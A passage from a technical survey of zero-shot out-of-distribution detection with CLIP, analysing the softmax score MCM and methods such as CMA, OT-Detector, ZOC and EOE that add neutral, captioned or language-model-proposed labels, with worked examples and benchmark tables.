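Part of the explanation is the average logit. The last layer of a classifier computes $f_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i$ for each class, where $z$ is the image's feature vector and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias for class $i$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the softmax probability of the true class. For one image, the gradient of this loss with respect to $w_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,z$, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero across classes, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weights.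 That sum starts near zero, and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The same argument holds for the biases.

As a result, the average logit is close to zero for every image, and the largest logit is already about the gap between the best class and the average. CLIP's class vectors come from a text encoder, and nothing forces them to sum to zero. An image's average cosine is its dot product with the average of the text vectors. The prompts share most of their words, so the text vectors have a large common part, and some images lie closer to it than others. The average cosine therefore measures a general similarity that varies between images and has to be subtracted.

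The effect of the softmax also depends on the scale of the logits. Ming and colleagues point out that cross-entropy heavily penalizes a classifier whose logits are all alike, so training pushes the true class's logit far above the others. Suppose one image has logits of 12, 2 and 1 and another has 8, 2 and 1. The largest logits differ by 4, but the largest softmax probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.9999 and 0.997. CLIP's cosine similarities are much smaller, and at a temperature of 1 their softmax probabilities never come near 1. So although MCM and a classifier's confidence use the same softmax formula, in MCM it amounts to subtracting the mean similarity, while in the classifier it shrinks the differences between the most confident images.

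Ming and colleagues give another reason why CLIP's cosines vary so little. Contrastive training at a small temperature spreads vectors evenly over a sphere, and evenly spread points in 512 dimensions are nearly the same distance from one another. An OOD image should then have almost the same cosine with every class name. They use this as an assumption in a theorem.

### The softmax theorem

The theorem compares MCM's false-positive rate with that of max-logit. For an OOD image, let $s_{(1)}$ be its largest cosine and $s_{(2)}$ its second-largest. The assumption is that there is a number $\delta$ such that every OOD image satisfies

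$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne \hat{y}} \left(s_{(2)} - s_i\right) < \delta$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the best-matching name. In words, if we set the best name aside, the remaining names lie on average less than $\delta$ below the runner-up. Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for MCM and $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ the threshold for max-logit ("wo" for "without softmax"). The theorem states that MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD images than max-logit does whenever the temperature $\tau$ is greater than

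$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)\left(\lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{(2)}\right)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

The proof shows that any OOD image that passes MCM's threshold also passes the max-logit threshold. MCM accepts an image when the sum of $e^{(s_i - s_{(1)})/\tau}$ over all names is at most $1/\lambda$. Because $e^x \ge 1 + x$, such an image must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(s_{(1)} - s_i\right) \ge \left(K - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\tau$$

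so its best cosine must exceed the others by a certain total amount. The assumption limits how much of this total can come from names far below the runner-up. The rest has to come from the lead of $s_{(1)}$ over $s_{(2)}$, which puts a lower limit on $s_{(1)}$. When $\tau$ is greater than $T$, that limit is above $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$.

Ming and colleagues checked the bound with ImageNet-100 as the ID list and iNaturalist as the OOD set. They read $\lambda^{\text{wo}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$ off their plots. With $K = 100$, these values give a bound of $T \approx 0.65$. They use a temperature of 1, which is above this bound, so they conclude that the softmax is provably better here.

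The check is too fragile to support that conclusion. The denominator of $T$ is $K\lambda - 1$, and $\lambda$ is barely above $1/K$, so a small change in $\lambda$ changes $T$ a lot. Any threshold between 0.0105 and 0.0115 rounds to 0.011. At 0.0115, $T$ is about 0.46, and at 0.0105 it is about 1.25, which is above the temperature they use. The bound holds at temperature 1 only if the true threshold is above roughly 0.0106, and two significant figures are too few to tell whether it is.

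Raising the temperature doesn't rescue the bound either, because the threshold $\lambda$ depends on the temperature. MCM's scores move toward $1/K$ as the temperature rises, so the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images moves with them. Let $g$ be the gap between the best and the average cosine for an image exactly at the threshold. At high temperatures $\lambda$ is about $(1 + g/\tau)/K$, and if we put this into the formula, the condition $\tau > T$ becomes approximately

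$$g > \lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{(2)}$$

The theorem in effect requires a threshold gap of about 0.06 or more, whatever the temperature. For example, a gap of 0.10 gives $\lambda = 0.011$ at temperature 1 and $\lambda \approx 0.0101$ at temperature 10, and $T$ rises from 0.65 to about 6.0.

The theorem also treats $s_{(2)}$ as one number, but it varies from image to image, and the guarantee needs the condition to hold for every image. For example, an OOD image whose best cosine is 0.25, second-best is 0.16 and average is 0.14 satisfies the assumption with $\delta = 0.03$, but its $T$ is about 1.4. MCM accepts this image because its gap is 0.11, while max-logit rejects it because 0.25 is below 0.26. The theorem excludes such images only by requiring a temperature above their $T$.

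Some $\delta$ always satisfies the assumption, since cosines lie between −1 and 1, so what matters is how small $\delta$ is. MCM does worse than max-logit on Oxford-Pet, so the theorem's condition on the temperature must fail there. The proof is sound, but it does not let a user predict whether the softmax will help on a new list. The measured error rates are better evidence that the softmax helps on ImageNet-1k.

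### Choosing a temperature

At a temperature of 1 or more, MCM measures the gap in similarity between the best name and the average name, while at 0.01 it measures the classifier's confidence in its top label. At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two names by 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by about 150. With a short list, only the names close to the best one therefore affect the score.

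The maximum softmax probability can rank two images in opposite orders at different temperatures. Suppose the class list is violin, cello and teapot. A photograph of a violin has cosines of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.12 with these labels, and an OOD image has 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19. At a temperature of 1, the violin scores higher, 0.352 to 0.346. At 0.01, the violin scores 0.50 and the OOD image 0.99, because the violin's probability is split between the violin and cello labels. A low temperature would also reject a viola, which is not on the list and resembles both instruments, but in this example it can't do so without rejecting the violin.

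The gap is better for deciding whether the image shows anything on the list. The low temperature has an advantage if the aim is to abstain whenever the predicted label may be wrong, since the two labels for the violin photograph are about equally likely.

The distinction is less clear when the list of names is long. If 999 names all have similarities 0.07 below the best one, each gets only about a thousandth of the best name's weight at a temperature of 0.01. Together, though, they take nearly half of the probability, so the score falls even though no single name is close to the best one.

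Most experiments that vary the temperature stay in the range where the score depends on the gap between the highest similarity and the rest. Ming and colleagues found in their test with ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist that a softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with max-logit, and that a temperature of 10 gave similar results. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a variant of MCM with extra text at thirteen temperatures between 0.1 and 64 on the ImageNet-1k benchmark. Its average FPR95 stayed between 32.4% and 33.0% at every temperature except 0.4, where the reported 28.89% looks like a copying error because the Textures entry in that row repeats the Places entry.

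The gap reading predicts these flat results, but they don't show how a temperature of 0.01 would perform. Scores that add labels from outside the ID list tend to use 0.01 because one close match to an added label should count for more than thousands of poor ones.

### Neutral text in place of unseen labels

One way to correct for general similarity is to subtract the average cosine over the list. Another is to measure that similarity directly by comparing the image with a sentence that would fit any image.

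Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, do this with a single sentence. Their task is anomaly detection, in which one class is normal and everything else is an anomaly. MCM is no use with only one name, so they add a second text, "a photo of something", and apply a softmax to the two cosines at a temperature of 0.01. Written so that higher means more normal, the score is

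$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,(s_{\text{class}}(x) - s_{\text{something}}(x))}}$$

With two prompts, the softmax score depends only on the difference between the image's cosine similarities to them. Changing the temperature would not change the ranking of the images, so AUROC would stay the same.

They tested the score by treating each class of a dataset as normal in turn and the remaining classes as anomalies. The last column of the table gives the best result among the detectors they trained from scratch or quoted, most of which were also trained on random images as examples of anomalies.

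| Dataset | AUROC, CLIP with "something", no training | AUROC, best detector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 | 99.88% | 97.7% |
| CUB (bird species) | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 59.0% | 98.4% |

The result on CUB is the most impressive, because the anomalies are also birds. Given one species name and one generic sentence, CLIP separated a species from 199 others better than any of the detectors trained from scratch. The result on MNIST is close to chance. The image features are probably adequate, since CLIP reached 96.0% after Liznerski and colleagues fine-tuned it on normal digits and outside examples. The text is more likely the problem, because "a photo of" describes a scanned digit poorly.

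With a full list of names, one neutral sentence would have almost no effect at a temperature of 1, since it would be one term among a thousand in the average. Lee and colleagues solve this by adding as many neutral prompts as there are ID names. Their method is Concept Matching with Agent (CMA). The "agents" are just fixed sentences, such as "a large photo of the scene we live in", which a language model wrote and the researchers selected by hand. The score is the softmax probability of the best ID name, with the neutral prompts in the denominator:

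$$S_{\text{CMA}}(x) = \max_{i \le K} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $n_m(x)$ is the cosine between the image and neutral prompt $m$, $M$ normally equals $K$, and $\tau$ is 1. A neutral prompt can lower the score but can't become the predicted label. The ID prompts are bare class names, such as "cat" rather than "a photo of a cat".

The approximation that explains MCM also explains CMA. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average cosine over the ID names, $\bar{n}$ the average over the neutral prompts, and $k = M/K$. At a temperature of 1, the score ranks images approximately by

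$$\left(\max_i s_i - \bar{s}\right) + \frac{k}{1+k}\left(\bar{s} - \bar{n}\right)$$

The first term is the same gap as in MCM. The second measures how much better the whole list fits the image than neutral text does, which restores the information that MCM discards on narrow lists. MCM could not separate the pug from the beach in the earlier example. If the pug has a cosine of 0.20 with the neutral prompts and the beach has 0.21, then with $k = 1$ the pug scores about 0.048 and the beach about −0.022.

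The formula also accounts for how the number of neutral prompts affects the results. Lee and colleagues found that FPR95 fell quickly as $k$ grew to 0.5 and more slowly afterwards, and they settled on $k = 1$. The weight $k/(1+k)$ likewise rises quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching a third at $k = 0.5$, a half at 1 and two thirds at 2.

On the ImageNet-1k benchmark with CLIP-B/16, CMA averaged an FPR95 of 32.79% and an AUROC of 93.05%, against 42.82% and 90.76% for MCM in the same comparison. It also did well on narrow class lists, as its second term would suggest. Its FPR95 was 0.00% on CUB-200 and 0.42% on Oxford-Pet, against 7.09% and 1.70% for MCM, though plain max-logit did better on Oxford-Pet, at 0.14%. In the near-OOD test with ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, CMA halved MCM's error, from 12.91% to 6.2%.

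The largest improvement on the ImageNet-1k benchmark was on the contaminated Places set, where FPR95 fell from 44.76% to 29.86%. A neutral prompt that describes a scene lowers the score of a landscape with a bale of hay, and the benchmark counts that as a correct rejection even though "hay" is an ImageNet-1k class. The improvement on iNaturalist, from 30.94% to 23.84%, is smaller but easier to believe.

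The choice of neutral prompt changed the average FPR95 by up to 19.95 points in Lee and colleagues' tests. If the headline result comes from the best prompt, the worst one has an FPR95 of about 53%, ten points worse than using no neutral text. The best prompt also depends on the OOD images. "A large photo of the scene we live in" did poorly on average but had its best result on SUN, which consists of scenes. A user who doesn't know what the OOD images will look like therefore can't tell which prompt will work best.

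Part of the sensitivity may come from prompt length. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues matched images with meaningless placeholder strings and found that longer strings had higher cosine similarities. They attribute this to CLIP's training on full captions. If so, a long neutral sentence has an advantage over a bare class name regardless of what the image shows, and this shifts the score.

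### Optimal transport over a batch of images

OT-Detector corrects the cosines by using other test images instead of extra text. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, borrow the method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one set of points to another as cheaply as possible. Each of $n$ test images holds a mass of $1/n$, each of the $K$ class names must receive $1/K$, and moving mass from an image to a name costs one minus their cosine. An added entropy term keeps the solution smooth and quick to compute. If $p_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from image $i$ to name $j$, the solution has the form

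$$n\,p_{ij} = \frac{b_j\, e^{90\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} b_l\, e^{90\, s_{il}}}$$

This is a softmax at a temperature of 1/90, or about 0.011, with an extra weight $b_j$ for each name. The weights ensure that all names receive the same total mass, so a name that matches too many images gets a smaller weight. The first of OT-Detector's two scores is the largest $p_{ij}$ for the image, which is a reweighted version of MCM at a low temperature. The second depends on the image's total transport cost and is a weighted average of its cosines. The best matches dominate this average, so the score resembles max-logit. The final score is a weighted sum of the two, so it combines class confidence with the general level of the cosines, which MCM discards.

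On the ImageNet-1k benchmark with CLIP-B/16, the FPR95 was 31.30% for the first score, 43.76% for the second and 29.54% for their sum. A further step lowered the FPR95 to 23.65%. This step takes 256 random crops of each image, keeps those with the same predicted label as the whole image, and averages the features of the 20 crops with the largest score gap between their top two labels. On four near-OOD tests built from subsets of ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 7.98%, compared with 22.66% for MCM.

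The headline figure is somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the weight between the two scores separately for each OOD dataset. The best single weight in their results gives an average of 24.75%, only about one point worse. The equal-mass rule is a bigger concern. It suits ImageNet, whose validation set has 50 images of every class, but if a user's photographs were mostly of dogs, the rule would force some of their mass onto unrelated names. An image's score also depends on which other images are in the batch. The crops add 256 passes through the image encoder for each image, whereas MCM needs one pass in total.

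## Unseen labels proposed by a captioner or a language model

Neutral prompts take some of the softmax's probability away from the listed classes, but they fit every image only loosely. A label for what the OOD image shows should work better, as "tree" would for the tree that CLIP classified as a bird. Such labels are hard to find before knowing which images will arrive.

### Giving CLIP the names of the outliers

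Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested what happens when the user does know. They gave CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP that cuts images into coarser patches than CLIP-B/16, the names of the ID classes together with the names of the OOD classes. They then applied one softmax to all the similarities and added up the probabilities of the ID names. With $M$ unseen labels and $n_m(x)$ as the cosine between the image and unseen label $m$, the score is

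$$S_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m(x)/\tau}}$$

This score sums the probabilities of the ID labels instead of taking the largest, as MCM does, so a violin whose probability is split between "violin" and "cello" still counts fully as ID. Without unseen labels, the sum is always 1 and the score can't separate ID from OOD images.

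One good unseen label can make a large difference. In the three-name example from the discussion of the softmax, the ID image had cosines of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.18, and the OOD image had 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25. Suppose we add an unseen label with a cosine of 0.30 to the OOD image and 0.16 to the ID image. At a temperature of 0.01, the ID names' total probability drops from 1 to about 0.07 for the OOD image but stays above 0.999 for the ID image. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 0.742 for the OOD image and 0.759 for the ID image, so the ID image scores higher by only 0.017. The low temperature works better here because it turns a lead of 0.03 in cosine into a factor of 20 in probability.

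Fort and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs from 10 and 100 everyday classes, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For SVHN, the only unseen label was the word "number".

| ID classes | OOD images | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, with OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
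| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

Both figures are 94.68% because the softmax includes both lists. Swapping the roles of the datasets then turns each score into one minus itself and reverses which images should score higher, so AUROC doesn't change. The detector is now an ordinary classifier that sorts images into two known groups of classes.

It does this about as well as a person. Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 CIFAR images by hand and reached an AUROC of 95.90%. Some errors are unavoidable because CIFAR-10 contains a fox labeled as a cat, and its "automobile" class includes many vans, which are labeled "bus" in CIFAR-100.

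This method needs the names of the OOD classes, which a user rarely knows. Fort and colleagues describe it as a very weak form of outlier exposure, which means training a detector on examples of outliers. They suggest it for applications where the user has no outlier images but knows what the outliers are called. For example, someone who sorts wildlife photographs can guess that people, cars and empty fields will turn up. But those three labels would not particularly help a detector flag a tent. Fort and colleagues also tried making unseen labels by putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this had an AUROC of 61.37%, worse than using the ID names alone.

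### Candidate labels from a captioner

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, call it impractical to assume that OOD names are known, and instead have a captioning model propose labels for each test image. Their method, ZOC, needs some training, but not on ID images. It adds a text decoder, which writes a sentence one word at a time, on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. They trained the decoder, a 24-layer BERT model, for 25 epochs on MS-COCO captions.

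At test time, the decoder generates a description from CLIP's features for the image. ZOC pools the decoder's 35 most likely words at each position as candidate labels, rather than using the description itself, because a good caption contains only a few useful words. A ten-word caption can therefore yield up to 350 candidates. Esmaeilpour and colleagues chose 35 using COCO's validation images, where the meaningful words usually appeared among the top 35.

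ZOC then puts every ID name and every candidate into the prompt "This is a photo of a ⟨label⟩" and applies a softmax over all of them, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. The OOD score is the total probability of the candidates, which equals $1 - S_{\text{in}}$.

Many of the pooled words are fillers such as "the". These can change AUROC, although Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that they can't because they appear in every description. Suppose that, before the softmax divides by the total, image A has a weight of 1 on the ID names and 1 on the candidates, and image B has weights of 10 and 11. Their OOD scores are 0.50 and 0.52. If a filler adds a weight of 5 to both, the scores become 0.86 and 0.62, which reverses their order. The effect is probably small in practice, since "a photo of a the" is unlikely to match any image well.

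The main illustration in the ZOC paper is a photograph of a boat, with airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog as the ID names. The decoder never proposed "boat", but ZOC still flagged the image because other proposed words fit it better than the six ID names. An incorrect candidate can work if it is closer to the image than any ID name, which is easy when the list is short and contains nothing like a boat.

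Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five benchmarks that split a dataset's classes into ID and OOD. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 as ID and animals from CIFAR-100 as OOD. The table compares the AUROC of ZOC with that of plain CLIP's maximum softmax probability and that of CAC, which trains a classifier with ID labels, here starting from CLIP's weights.

| Benchmark | ID classes | OOD classes | CLIP, maximum softmax | CLIP with CAC, trained on ID images | ZOC |
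|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 80 | 78.1% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 94.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 95.0% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 80.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Average | | | 87.3% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

ZOC beats the plain softmax on every benchmark, so the candidates add information that CLIP's ID similarities lack. Esmaeilpour and colleagues overstate the result when they write that ZOC outperforms all baselines by a large margin. CAC beats it on CIFAR-100 and ties with it on TinyImageNet, and the average difference between the two methods is only 1.1 points. Still, ZOC uses no labeled ID images, so matching a detector trained on them is a good result.

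The advantage over CAC disappears on the two benchmarks with twenty ID names. The errors on TinyImageNet suggest why. Many tractors had low OOD scores because "school bus" and "go-kart" were among the ID names, many koalas matched "orangutan" or "German shepherd", and one photograph of guacamole passed as ID because of "frying pan". ID images can also look OOD. The decoder describes an espresso as "coffee" because COCO's captions rarely use the more specific word, and in one ID image "coffee" and other candidates took so much probability from "espresso" that the image looked OOD.

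### Why ZOC fails on a thousand classes

The espresso problem is typical on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, where Jiang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 85.19% for ZOC, about twice MCM's 43.93% in the same comparison.

When there are a thousand ID classes, much of a captioner's everyday vocabulary overlaps in meaning with the ID names. For a photograph of a golden retriever, an ImageNet class, a captioner will likely propose "dog" and "puppy". Suppose that "golden retriever" has a cosine of 0.29 with the photograph and that "dog" and "puppy" have 0.28 each. At a temperature of 0.01, the ID name gets only 58% of the probability. If a photograph of a fern has a cosine of 0.22 with both its best ID name and the candidate "plant", the ID name gets 50%. The two images have nearly the same score, although only the first clearly matches an ID class. Removing candidates that exactly repeat ID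 names doesn't help, because neither "dog" nor "puppy" is an ImageNet-1k class name.

Ming and colleagues tried to fix the method with a stronger captioning model and a filter for candidates that overlap with the ID names, but MCM still did better. A stronger captioner can't solve the problem by itself, because its words also fit ID images more closely. The filter then has to determine whether "puppy" is a new class or another word for a listed one, which is about as hard as the original task.

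### Labels from a language model that sees only the class list

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose the labels before any image arrives. Their method, EOE, gives a language model the list of ID names and asks for other classes that look similar. The language model never sees an image, and the method needs no training. Most of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they averaged the results over three separately generated label lists.

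Cao and colleagues wrote three prompts, one for each kind of OOD image they expected.

| Expected OOD images | What the prompt asks for | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the ID classes | Group the ID classes into broad visual categories, then list classes that look like these categories but have no direct relation to them | 500 |
| Near the ID classes | For each ID class, list categories that look like it but belong to a different domain | 3 per ID class |
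| Fine-grained, such as unlisted bird species | List other species of the same type that are not in the dataset | 500 |

Visual similarity matters because the OOD images that a detector misses are the ones that look like a listed class. Detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked for visually dissimilar classes or dropped the similarity requirement.

As with the boat, the labels need not name the real OOD classes. For ImageNet-10, whose names include warplane and container ship, the language model proposed "submarine". Photographs of steam locomotives, which are OOD in this test, matched "submarine" better than any other label, ID or proposed, so EOE could flag them. With ImageNet-20 as the ID list, images of antelopes matched the proposed label "giraffe".

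The score rewards a strong match with an ID name and penalizes a strong match with a proposed label:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \frac{\max_{i \le K} e^{s_i(x)} - \beta \max_{m \le M} e^{n_m(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m(x)}}$$

The temperature is 1, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty, is 0.25 in the main results. Since the temperature is high, the approximation that explains MCM applies here too. If $\bar{a}$ is the average cosine over all $K + M$ labels, EOE ranks images approximately by

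$$\left(\max_i s_i - \bar{a}\right) - \beta\left(\max_m n_m - \bar{a}\right)$$

The EOE expression takes the amount by which the best ID name stands out and subtracts a quarter of the amount by which the best proposed label stands out. In the three-name example, MCM's gap is 0.05 for the ID image and 0.01 for the OOD image. With the added label, the EOE expression gives about 0.072 and −0.008, so the difference between the two images doubles from 0.04 to about 0.08.

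When $\beta = 0$ in the formula, the proposed labels affect the score only through the average, and Cao and colleagues note that this effect is small. When $\beta = 1$, the average cancels out and the score is the best ID cosine minus the best proposed one. This resembles the difference between the two highest cosines, which performed very poorly in Ming and colleagues' tests. In the near-OOD tests, the average FPR95 was 11.45% at $\beta = 0$, 9.07% at 0.25 and 31.30% at 1.

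The best value of $\beta$ was 0.25 for the near-OOD tests, 0.5 for ImageNet-1k and 0.75 for the fine-grained tests. Cao and colleagues used 0.25 for all their main results rather than tuning it for each test, so some of those results could be better.

### What the proposed labels add

The table gives FPR95 with CLIP-B/16. The last column gives the result for EOE's score with the real names of the OOD classes in place of the language model's guesses. This is a practical upper limit on the performance of any method that proposes labels.

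| Test | MCM | Max-logit | EOE | Real OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four narrow lists (birds, cars, food, pets), far-OOD | 2.68% | 0.69% | 0.21% | no average |
| ImageNet-1k, the usual four OOD sets | 42.77% | 69.08% | 30.09% | no average |
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, both directions | 11.20% | 11.85% | 9.07% | 0.20% |
| Four narrow lists, each split into ID and OOD halves | 68.72% | 64.11% | 60.52% | 40.01% |
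| ImageNet-1k against NINCO | 79.40% | 80.35% | 73.63% | no figure |
| ImageNet-1k against SSB-hard | 88.71% | 88.25% | 85.99% | no figure |

EOE's largest improvement is on the ImageNet-1k benchmark. On iNaturalist, the cleanest of the sets, FPR95 fell from 30.92% to 12.29%, which is more than a third of the points gained across iNaturalist, SUN and Places. Contamination may inflate the gains on the other two. On Textures, EOE had about the same FPR95 as MCM (57.53% against 57.85%), perhaps because the language model lists objects, while the classes in Textures are adjectives such as "striped".

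On the narrow lists, the far-OOD test is too easy to show much difference between the methods. Max-logit already has an error below 1%, so EOE improves on it by only half a percentage point.

EOE's near-OOD improvement over MCM depends on which MCM result is used for comparison. With ImageNet-20 as the ID list, Cao and colleagues got an FPR95 of 17.40% for MCM, but Ming and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both got about 13% on the same test. EOE's 13.93% is better than the first figure and slightly worse than the other two. On this list, EOE also had to remove proposed labels whose cosine similarity with an ID name was above 0.85, because otherwise too many ID images matched them.

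The fine-grained tests are the hardest because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution halves of the classes are the same kind of thing, such as birds, cars, dishes or pets. Cao and colleagues write that EOE improves on MCM by 3.59 points on these tests, but their figures show an improvement of 8.20 points over MCM and 3.59 over max-logit. On car models, max-logit did better than EOE (72.18% against 76.83%).

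Even with the real OOD names, the fine-grained error is 40.01%, and 61.23% for bird species. A better language model could close the gap between EOE and the real names, but it can't go much further, because CLIP doesn't recognize many bird species well enough to use a correct name. In the near-OOD tests, however, the real names almost eliminate the error, so the quality of the labels limits EOE there.

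The real names also lowered FPR95 on Places to 13.24%, which is suspiciously low. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 59.5% of Places images contain an ImageNet object, so a detector that accepts only 13.24% of Places images as ID must reject at least three quarters of those with an ID object. This is probably partly because labels such as "hayfield" take probability away from "hay".

Two further results suggest that EOE is fairly robust. In the ImageNet-10 test, it had a lower FPR95 with labels from Claude 2 or the small open model LLaMA2-7B than with labels from GPT-3.5, so it doesn't depend on one language model. When Cao and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with black-and-white sketches of the same thousand classes, average FPR95 rose to 70.13% for MCM but only to 42.94% for EOE.

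### Describing the listed classes instead

A language model can also describe the ID classes themselves. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for visual features that distinguish each class in a photo. For "goldfish", it listed features including a long, flowing tail and dorsal fins. Each feature becomes a prompt of the form "goldfish which has dorsal fins", and the class's similarity to an image is the average of its prompts' similarities to that image.

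These descriptions made CLIP a better classifier on all five ID lists, but a worse detector on four of them.

| ID list | Gain in accuracy from descriptions | FPR95, names only | FPR95, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 3.98 points | 42.74% | 48.99% |
| CUB-200 | 1.40 points | 7.09% | 4.72% |
| Stanford Cars | 1.70 points | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Food-101 | 2.89 points | 1.86% | 3.86% |
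| Oxford-Pet | 5.04 points | 1.70% | 3.52% |

Dai and colleagues blame hallucination. For "hen", the language model listed a featherless head and webbed legs, which hens don't have. They also found that the descriptions raised the similarity of ID images to their own classes, but raised the highest similarity of OOD images to any class as well. False features are probably only part of the reason. Goldfish have small black eyes and a small mouth, but so do many animals that aren't on the class list. Such a feature helps the classifier if it favors the right class over the other listed ones, but it also raises the similarity of unlisted animals to that class.

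To fix this, they use a description only when the language model gives it consistently. They request several descriptions of each class and use each one to retrieve the 50 best-matching images from a pool of 50,000. Two descriptions agree if the cosine between their sets of retrieved images is above 0.9, meaning the sets share more than 45 of the 50 images. If the largest group of agreeing descriptions makes up at least half of the total, they use a description for the class. Otherwise, they use only the class name.

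The filter tests whether the language model generates the same feature repeatedly, so a false feature that appears every time will pass. The image pool also weakens the claim that the method is zero-shot. Dai and colleagues drew it at random from ImageNet's training set, so when ImageNet-1k is the ID list, the pool consists of unlabeled ID images.

With the filter, the average FPR95 on the ImageNet-1k benchmark was 40.45%, about two points lower than MCM's. Nearly all of the improvement was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 30.91% to 23.67%. It fell by less than a point on each of the other three sets.

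Dai and colleagues then added an object detector that recognizes 600 kinds of object. In a picture of a barber shop, it might find a mirror, a chair and a sink. The method compares these words with the text for each class. This lowered the average FPR95 to 37.71%. Without the filter, the same system had an FPR95 of 47.87%, worse than MCM.

EOE's 30.09% on the same benchmark is considerably better, although the two methods use language models of similar age. Descriptions of listed classes can pull OOD images toward the list. Proposed outside labels avoid this because they can only pull images away from the list, but they risk pulling ID images away too.

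### Labels for each image or for each task

ZOC generates new labels for every image, while EOE generates one list for the whole task. They differ in how much compute they use, how their labels overlap with the ID names, and how much the user has to guess about the OOD images.

| | ZOC | EOE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Captioner that sees the test image | Language model that sees only the ID names |
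| Extra training | Decoder trained on COCO captions | None |
| Extra work per image | A decoder pass for each word, then up to 35 prompts per word | One dot product per label |
| Overlap with ID names | Arises anew with each image | The user can check it once |
| Guess about the OOD images | None | Far, near or fine-grained |

EOE needs much less computation than ZOC. For ImageNet-1k with 500 proposed labels, each image needs one pass through the image encoder and 1,500 dot products. ZOC could save some computation by encoding the decoder's entire vocabulary in advance, but it would still have to run the decoder on every image.

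A fixed list also makes scores easier to compare across images. ZOC sums the probabilities of its candidate labels, so a longer image description adds more candidates and may raise the OOD score for that reason alone. EOE uses the same labels for every image.

ZOC has the advantage of choosing candidate labels based on what the image shows, so the user doesn't have to predict them. EOE's labels can miss an entire kind of OOD image. With CIFAR-100 as the ID list and house numbers as OOD, EOE had an FPR95 of 68.47%, worse than MCM's 64.45%. The language model was unlikely to propose house numbers, since they don't look like anything in CIFAR-100. The single word "number" had been enough for Fort and colleagues to reach an AUROC of 99.67% on the same pair of datasets.

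Choosing among EOE's three prompts also requires some knowledge of what kind of OOD inputs to expect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and report that using the far-OOD prompt for every task still beats MCM in most cases. They also note that the language model may not know the ID classes, for example if these are new or highly specialized. In that case, they suggest describing the classes to the model or falling back to MCM.

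Multimodal language models, which accept images as input, can propose labels for each image without a separate captioner, but like ZOC, they can give ID objects names other than their ID labels. A fixed list may instead contain nothing close to the OOD image. Making the list longer is an easy way to reduce that risk, and a dictionary can supply many more labels than the 500 that Cao and colleagues requested.

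## Negative labels mined from a large dictionary

Jiang and colleagues introduced NegLabel in the paper already cited for its MCM results. The method takes its unseen labels from WordNet, a dictionary that organizes English words by meaning. NegLabel's list has ten thousand words, so most images outside the ID classes should match some of them.

### Choosing the words

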